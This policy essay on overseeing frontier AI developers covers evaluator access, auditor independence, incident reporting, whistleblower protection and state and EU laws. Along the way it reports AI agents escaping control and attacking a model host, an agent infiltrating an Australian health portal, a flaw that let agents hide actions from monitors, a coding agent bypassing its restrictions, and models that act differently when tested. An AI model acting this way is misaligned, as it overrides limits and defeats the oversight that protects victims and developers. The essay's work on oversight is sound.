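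Revenue is also hard to measure. Google sells AI as part of many other products and would have to agree on how much of its income counts. A laboratory that trains a powerful model before it sells anything would pay nothing, although it might need as much inspection as OpenAI. A minimum fee tied to spending on computing power would make it contribute. A start-up with $10 million in revenue and a modest model would owe $10,000 under the basic levy, so the levy itself would hardly keep newcomers out.

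### Who should sit on the board

Hassabis asks for a majority of independent experts, but if the majority is narrow, one of them could decide a vote. A board of eleven might have six independent members, three from the companies, one from the government and one from the open-source community. If the five non-independent members vote together, they need only one independent member to win. Eight independent seats out of eleven would be a stronger safeguard. So would requiring most of the independent members to agree before a standard is loosened.

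Independence is also hard to define in a field this small. Paul Christiano, whom the Authority's founders were considering as a scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. Few people know more about the subject, and he could be valuable as an adviser, but he should not hold an independent seat. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the money for AI safety research, and that this makes researchers reluctant to criticise the company. That is probably too sweeping, and the group was campaigning against Anthropic at the time. Even so, the rules should cover the sources of a candidate's research grants as well as their salary.

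The companies should not choose the independent members. A committee of scientific academies, consumer groups and public officials could appoint them for a single long term, so that nobody has to please the industry to be reappointed. Members and senior inspectors could also agree not to work for a frontier developer, or hold shares in one, for two years after they leave. This would put off some good candidates, so the body would have to pay enough to make up for it.

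### How capture would show

Capture happens when an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It rarely involves a bribe. Inspectors come to like the people they inspect, and depend on them for information and perhaps for their next job. Directors learn which subjects lead to unpleasant meetings. The Authority would start closer to capture than most regulators because its members are founding it.

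Outsiders could see some signs of capture. If every developer gets top marks for two years while accidents continue, the marks are probably too generous. Other signs are departing staff going mostly to member companies, a budget cut just after a harsh report, and repeated exceptions for whichever company is about to launch a model. None of these proves capture by itself, and a good record may mean that the members have improved. The body could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often it has delayed a test or release, and by letting a public agency repeat some of its inspections without warning.

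## Getting independent evaluators, auditors and incident reports

An oversight body can judge a developer only on what its inspectors see, and developers still largely decide what they see. Outside evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, while auditors check whether the company kept its promises, for example whether it stopped a training run after a model escaped. The same few organisations often do both, and the press tends to use the words interchangeably. When a company shuts both out, the public depends on accident reports, employees who are willing to talk, and any traces a model leaves on other people's computers.

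### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an outsider can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, through an ordinary account | How the released product responds | Unreleased models, and what the model could do without its filters |
| Private testing before release | Dangerous abilities, before customers get the model | How the developer trained the model and uses it internally |
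| Documents and interviews | Whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims | Whatever the company leaves out of the files |
| Supervised work on site | Flaws in the company's code and monitoring | Anything outside the agreed task |
| Employee-level presence | Daily practice, informal warnings, changes of plan | Exempted material, and what the staff themselves do not know |

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* points out that companies can restrict accounts and that many block certain requests. A researcher with an ordinary account who tests a model by asking for dangerous instructions looks just like a customer who wants them, and may lose the account. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues therefore recommended safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from punishment for their research.

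Some evaluators get private access to a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of such testing to GPT-4. By 2025, OpenAI was letting some outsiders test versions with the safety filters switched off, or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. But the longest continuous access any outsider had before a release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

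That may be long enough to find a dangerous ability, but showing that a model will behave well is harder. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive and to recognise a test could appear harmless during the test and act differently afterwards. Its staff want "white-box" access to the calculations inside the model. They could then look for signals that the model has recognised a test, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one, and alter those signals to see whether its behaviour changes.

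With documents and interviews, evaluators can focus on the company's argument rather than the model. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further early in 2026 and let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

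Evaluators who work on site can find faults that they could not find by talking to a model. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, using its internal code and documentation. They found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, as Reuters reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to bypass its restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two researchers had not checked this.

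Inside access can also change outsiders' view of the whole field. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed.

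Even good access is of little use without time and staff. The three researchers who investigated the July attack initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

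### The September pledges

Anthropic's pledge of 12 September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-level access, was the first step of Dario Amodei's pacing plan. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would offer "employee-like access" too. The companies have since signed these agreements:

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company laptops and office space; Anthropic cannot veto findings |
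| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
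| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR seems to have negotiated well.

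Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, fall further short. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four evaluators can read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only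 two of them seemed able to talk to employees at all.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A containment standard depends on that check. For example, an evaluator who studies whether a model schemes will not learn whether a duty officer stopped a run within 30 minutes of an alarm.

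OpenAI answers that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its caution is partly justified. Companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of METR's access keys this year, though the key only gave access to public models. Four months inside a company is also far more than the three weeks of remote testing that OpenAI offered in 2025. But Altman promised more than a series of limited research projects, and OpenAI had not kept that promise by late November.

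### Why auditors want to please

An auditor usually depends on the company it audits. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR testified at a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, "so that they want to continue to work with us".

An evaluator can depend on AI developers without taking fees from them. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could invite another evaluator next time, and METR would lose the access it most needs.

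Other evaluators have more direct interests at stake. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Faculty may do honest work, but if it embarrassed Anthropic, Accenture would risk losing more than the evaluation contract.

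Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million by passing a false report and lose $10 million in future work if anyone found out. The expected loss is $10 million times the chance of detection, so lying stops being worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 10%. If re-checks expose half of the false reports they cover, someone has to re-check more than 20% of all reports to remove the incentive to lie.

Soft pressure raises the threshold. Suppose the developer would take $3 million of work elsewhere after an honest, critical report. A false report is then worth $4 million more to the auditor than a true one, and the chance of detection has to exceed 40% to make lying unprofitable. If someone other than the developer chose the next auditor, the auditor would no longer lose that $3 million by reporting honestly, and the threshold would fall back to 10%. Economists tested this kind of change in India.

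### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another arrangement and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

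The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for the new system, which ran for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining plants went on hiring auditors as before.

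Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. An improbable number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them.

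The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants that could no longer buy a good report apparently found it cheaper to cut pollution than to risk a penalty.

This is much stronger evidence than exists for any method of auditing AI, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the researchers tested several changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. AI also lacks some features of the Gujarat setting, which had a legal limit, a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it, and a standard way to measure smoke. A second engineer could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. Evaluators of AI disagree about what to measure, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

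Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients, but there are only about half a dozen leading American developers and a handful of organisations able to examine them. With three qualified evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and all three would still evaluate the same few companies year after year. Evaluators have different skills, so purely random assignment might send biologists to inspect a monitoring system.

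A central pool of money would do little for METR, which takes no fees. Taking away the developer's choice of evaluator would help more. In November, a panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies, alongside its plans to license auditors. The practice of re-checking auditors' work also carries over fairly well to AI evaluations. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, if the developer had to keep the copy and give the team access to it.

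### Reporting accidents without fear

Evaluators cannot watch everything, so developers also need a reason to report their own mistakes. The aviation industry learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the approach instructions and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

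The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to use it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who notices a danger sends NASA a report with their name on it. Analysts may call to ask questions. They then remove the names and other identifying details, return the identification slip to the sender as a receipt, and add the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search. If the danger is urgent, NASA warns the FAA and the industry. NASA has received more than two million of these reports.

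To encourage reporting, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must still report accidents through a separate, compulsory system.

A similar system for AI would need to send reports to a body that developers do not fear. The Commerce Department is a poor choice because it forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and developers would also distrust its testing centre, CAISI. A technical agency with no power to punish would be better. It could also run the register of failures that the signatories of the October letter want.

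Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI incidents than for aviation incidents. Thousands of pilots might make the same mistake on the same approach, but an account of a thousand agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even with the names removed. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to rely more on legal limits on how the authorities can use a report. It would also have to define a near miss clearly, because companies have many small failures and a vague rule would produce either too few reports or too many.

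### The Medicare incident

Australia had no such system in 2026, when an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, including a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's department led a quick review, and on 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations. The government called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

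The law firm's account doesn't give the date OpenAI learned of the intrusion or the date it told the government. Both are needed to judge the disclosure and choose a remedy. If OpenAI took a long time to notice the intrusion, it needed better monitoring, and a reporting deadline would have changed little. If it knew at once and waited to tell anyone, the problem was that it had no duty to report promptly or faced no penalty for delay.

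The July attack on Hugging Face shows how useful the dates can be. OpenAI reportedly needed several days to connect the intrusion with its own agents, so at least part of its ten-day delay in taking responsibility came from poor detection. A report form should therefore require the company to state when the incident began, when the first alarm sounded, when it realised its own model was responsible, and when it told the victim and the authorities.

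A deadline that starts only when the company discovers an incident gives it a reason not to look for one. If it has 48 hours from discovery and takes three weeks to search its logs, it can report after 23 days and still be on time. Regulators could require companies to search their logs at fixed intervals, and treat a long gap between the first alarm and the discovery as a failure in itself.

The Australian review recommended considering compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use certain voluntary disclosures against the company that made them. The government accepted the recommendations and announced a planned law on frontier AI the same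 day, but the announcement did not mention such protections.

The review also raised the possibility of changing criminal law to deal with serious misconduct, which could make companies more reluctant to confess. Aviation manages this conflict by protecting people who report accidental mistakes but not those who break rules deliberately. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that promptly reported a near miss could keep its protection, but it would lose that protection if it hid an intrusion or destroyed its logs. Victims should be able to sue in either case, because a company should not be able to cancel someone else's claim by reporting an incident.

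### Employees who speak up

A reporting system run by companies will miss whatever their managers choose not to report. Employees may know about it, but they risk their jobs if they tell outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the July attack.

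Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, but the dismissals can silence people whichever is true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. A researcher who sees a dangerous shortcut now has to guess whether describing it to an evaluator counts as safety work or a leak.

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime, which leaves a gap in AI, where a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. A better rule would protect anyone who reports a practice they reasonably believe creates a serious danger, even if the practice is legal and even if they turn out to be wrong. It should also cover contractors and former employees, as the California panel recommended, because they often know as much as current staff and have less protection.

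The law should name who can safely receive confidential information from an employee, such as a public agency and any evaluator working under contract at the company. A company could still dismiss an employee who sold its designs to a rival or posted them online. OpenAI's contract with Apollo works against this kind of protection, because a concerned researcher whom OpenAI had not approved would in effect be reporting to their employer first.

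### Watching from outside

If a company refuses access and its employees stay silent, outsiders have only the traces that its models leave in the world. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, weapons programme investigations and AI safety for *Signals in the Noise*, which identifies 12 kinds of trace and examines how well investigators could follow them.

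Investigators would start with the AI conversations that users publish, searching them for lying, scheming or refusals to follow instructions. One British project has already collected hundreds of incidents this way. Investigators can also compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does. An agent that does far more than its task requires, or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose, deserves a closer look.

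Public records of internet addresses and security certificates may also show an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself to new machines. An agent that relies on a frontier model has to contact one of a few large cloud providers each time it reasons, and Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable single place to look for signs of such an agent. The providers can see most of this traffic, but they are not the people who currently watch for dangerous AI.

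The paper presents these methods optimistically and describes them as independent of the AI companies, but it rates the chance of spotting unexpected connections or copies as low unless a regulator can demand private data. It also says that public evidence cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. An agent running entirely on its owner's computer leaves even fewer traces.

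The July attack, which came less than three weeks after the paper's date, supports this caution. Hugging Face's staff could not tell whose agents had attacked them, even from the company's private logs, and METR learned about the agents' message board only because OpenAI gave METR's researchers access. Outside evidence can show that something has happened and put pressure on a company to explain, but it rarely shows why it happened.

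Outside investigation is still worth paying for, because a company that knows outsiders may discover an incident has more reason to report it first. The money should come from outside the industry, as Bollinger and colleagues recommend, so that AI companies cannot end the work by cancelling a contract.

### Signs of failure

Companies can reduce evaluators' access without cancelling an agreement by shortening visits, taking weeks to answer a question or approving fewer employees for interviews. OpenAI acknowledged, for example, that METR's assessment of its training run would be narrower than METR had proposed. Evaluators should publish what they asked for, what they received and how long it took, so that readers can see whether a company becomes less open as its models grow more dangerous.

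Edited findings are another sign. In its report on early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its November report on Anthropic, METR said the company had redacted some of the key findings that most informed METR's view of the risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to speed up as well. This is plausible, but readers cannot check it. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

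An evaluator that never publishes an adverse report should also arouse suspicion. If an honest review has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault, independently of the others, ten reviews in a row would all be clean about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. METR has passed this test so far. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its reliance on a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic invited METR back, and gave it an office five months later.

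## Using state law and foreign market rules

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, but other developers don't have to invite anyone. A law can remove that choice, and it need not be national. A state, city or foreign government can bind a global company that has offices and staff on its territory or wants to sell to people there. California is home to much of the AI industry, and the European Union has about 450 million consumers. Both have passed laws on advanced AI, while the US Congress has not.

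### Why carmakers follow California

In 1966 California set the first limits on car exhaust in the United States, in response to severe smog in Los Angeles. A year later Congress took over regulating new cars and barred states from setting their own standards, but it let California apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to copy California's standards, and more than a dozen have adopted at least some of them. Together these states account for roughly a third of the country's new car sales. Carmakers often found it simpler to build one cleaner car for everyone than to design two, and the political scientist David Vogel called this spread of stricter rules the "California effect".

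Some carmakers cooperated with California even when the federal government objected. In 2019, as the first Trump administration prepared to withdraw California's waiver, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with the state to keep cutting emissions. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and dropped it a few months later.

In 2025, Congress cancelled the waiver for California's newest car rule, which would have required every new car sold in the state from 2035 to be a zero-emission vehicle or a plug-in hybrid. It also cancelled the waivers for two rules on trucks. Congress used a law that lets a simple majority in each house overturn recent federal regulations, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that a waiver was not such a regulation. President Trump signed the measures on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same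 day.

So a power that California had used for more than half a century became doubtful within weeks. But the state's AI laws do not need the federal permission that its car rules had always depended on. To override those laws, opponents have to get a new statute through Congress, which usually takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate.

### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how European rules spread to countries that never adopted them, which she called the "Brussels effect". She argues that five conditions make this possible. The market has to be large. Its regulators need the expertise and powers to enforce their rules, and they have to want stricter rules than other governments do. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to make different versions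 for different places. In 2023, for example, Apple gave its new iPhones worldwide the charging socket that European law was about to require.

The European market is clearly large enough to matter to AI companies, and its consumers will not move elsewhere. It is less certain that its regulators have enough engineers, and France and Germany have already lobbied for weaker requirements. The last condition holds for some AI rules but not for others. A developer trains a large model once, at enormous cost, for customers everywhere, so a rule about isolating or monitoring the training affects all of them. A rule about what a chatbot may say can lead the company to change only what Europeans see, or to not offer the product in Europe. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States, and in 2024 it withheld some of its new AI models from Europe.

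Companies cannot always separate customers this neatly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone after the June order against foreign users. But blocking a whole country is much simpler than checking each user's nationality.

The EU's rules also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. The state or country where a company has its laboratories has a better claim to regulate what happens inside them.

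### Cambridge regulates gene research

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made that claim in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment in the new NIH guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held heated public hearings, and the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments. The city then appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

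After months of listening to scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. In February the council turned the board's advice into an ordinance, the first American law on recombinant DNA. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on those it funded, but Cambridge made them binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, and banned P4 experiments. The city could fine a laboratory that broke the ordinance $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, and could also close it.

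Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city later became one of the industry's world centres. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deserve most of the credit, but the ordinance did not drive the industry away. It also gave companies settled rules while some neighbouring towns were still arguing about whether to admit them.

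The Cambridge council could use a containment standard that the NIH had just published. A city regulating AI would have no equivalent, and a state that wanted to copy Cambridge would first need an AI standard of similar quality.

### What the laws require

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
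| California, SB 813 | None for developers; the state will certify independent verification organisations | None | None for refusing an assessment | Signed September 2026 |
| California, AB 1405 | None for developers; creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence | None | None for hiring no auditor | Signed September 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
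| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Australia, planned standards | Safety and security duties for frontier AI, still to be settled | A review recommended considering a compulsory time limit | None yet | Not yet law |

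Illinois has a law, SB 315, similar to California's. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* groups it with New York's as a law built around disclosure.

California's SB 53 covers very few companies. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that it applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

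SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety measures. According to a California Assembly analysis, it sets no particular standard and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore publish a weak plan and follow it without breaking any rule. The law does cover internal use, so large developers have to tell the state about risks from models they never sell.

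The law also misses many accidents. CalMatters reports that companies mostly have to disclose only deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but a company's lawyers could dispute whether that clause applies until after the 15-day reporting deadline.

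SB 813 and AB 1405 make independent checking easier to buy, since a customer or an insurer could ask for a certified evaluator, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

### The shutdown order in California's November report

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by a state agency and four outside experts that recommends much stronger rules. The recommendations are not law, but under them the state would set minimum standards itself and require independent checks during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that required audits and a kill switch because he feared it would hold back innovation. He is now widely expected to run for president, and AI is an issue on which he can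 attack Trump. His change of mind may still be sincere, given what happened between the veto and the report.

One proposal is an emergency shutdown order, which would let a public authority stop a model at once, before a court reviews the order. If a developer's agents started breaking into hospital networks, the developer would have the first duty to stop them, using a plan prepared in advance with its cloud providers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* lists what such a plan would cover, including halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Outside testers would regularly check whether the plan worked, and whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

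If the company could not or would not act, officials would need evidence before they stepped in. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the test as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Legislators will have to choose these words carefully, because officials who had to show compelling evidence might wait for a second hospital to go down. A weaker test, such as a credible reason for concern, would let them act sooner but lead to more mistakes.

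Officials would then have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If cutting the agents' internet connection was enough, they could not order the company to withdraw its chatbot. Any order would take effect immediately. The company could challenge it and ask a judge for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Once the imminent danger had passed, officials would have to lift the order, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

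This procedure is better than the one that took Fable 5 offline in June, but it is still demanding. Officials would have to judge, perhaps within an hour, whether agents were out of control, and an agency used to earthquakes and wildfires would need AI specialists on call to do that. According to Al Bayan, the report also concedes that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable.

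### Faster reports and assigned auditors

Under the California plan, most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and he is openly campaigning for the plan. The wider definition matters at least as much as the shorter deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents that the law covers.

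Licensed evaluators would also continuously assess large developers and give the state their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence. CalMatters reports that the state might also assign evaluators to companies, as researchers did in Gujarat. Wiblin notes that the developer would have to prove it was complying, and a court could forbid further development until it did. Halting development is a strong penalty for a missing document, so judges would probably reserve it for serious or repeated failures.

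The panel also wants a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. This seems a poor choice of tax because, although the audits would be compulsory, the surcharge would give companies another reason to push for short ones.

### The cap on recursive self-improvement

The report's most ambitious idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. Developers would report each quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

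A cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for automated research does not limit the total amount. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100 units of computing power may use 20 for this research, and if it doubles its data centres to 200 units, it may use 40. Better algorithms would also let it do more research with the same 20 units. An absolute limit would avoid the first problem, but regulators would have to revise it often, and large companies would say that it punished them for their size.

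Companies could also relabel AI research as routine engineering. An AI system that cleans up training data, writes tests and repairs the training software is arguably doing either. Wiblin warns that the law will need a definition that prevents such relabeling. He also notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the standards, checks, reports and shutdown power but did not mention the cap.

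Timing may matter more than any of this. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgent law would take effect on signature, but it would need two thirds of the votes in each house. Democrats hold more seats than that, though they would all have to agree. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027, which is near the early end of expert opinion. Even on slower forecasts, a law that takes effect in 2028 would govern models quite unlike those its drafters had in mind.

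### What a fine costs, and what losing a market costs

For an AI company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. California's $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of revenue, although the state can fine a company for each violation separately.

Removal from the market could cost the company far more than the fine. If it had to withdraw its products everywhere, it would lose $3.3 billion in the first month. If only Europe shut it out, and Europe provided a fifth of its sales, it would lose about $670 million a month, and its losses would exceed the fine in less than two months.

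These figures overstate the damage, because revenue is not profit. A company that stops serving customers also stops paying for the computing they use. If computing takes up 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, a month without any sales costs the company $1.3 billion, only a little more than the fine. A month without European sales costs about $270 million, so the company could stay out of Europe for four and a half months before its losses exceeded the fine. A company that loses money on each customer might even save cash for a while by stopping sales.

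Removing an AI product from a market can put more pressure on a company than a one-time fine, because the removal lasts until the company does what the regulator wants. Customers who leave may never return, and investors in AI companies are mostly paying for growth. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy is a small part of OpenAI's market, so the company was probably also worried that other European regulators would follow.

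Removal also hurts the regulator's own citizens. Hospitals, schools and offices now rely on these systems, so a company may doubt that any government would switch them off. As a host, California has a more believable threat because it could order a company to stop training a model that nobody uses yet. The company would lose valuable time against its rivals, and no customer would notice.

For the same reasons, a mistaken shutdown order would be expensive. The company in this example earns about $110 million a day, so closing its whole business for 11 days would cost it as much revenue as the largest European fine, without any finding that it had broken the law. A judge should therefore hear the case within days and strictly enforce the rule about the least restrictive measure.

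### Can Washington overrule the states?

The most serious legal threat to state AI laws is pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Congress has considered it repeatedly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

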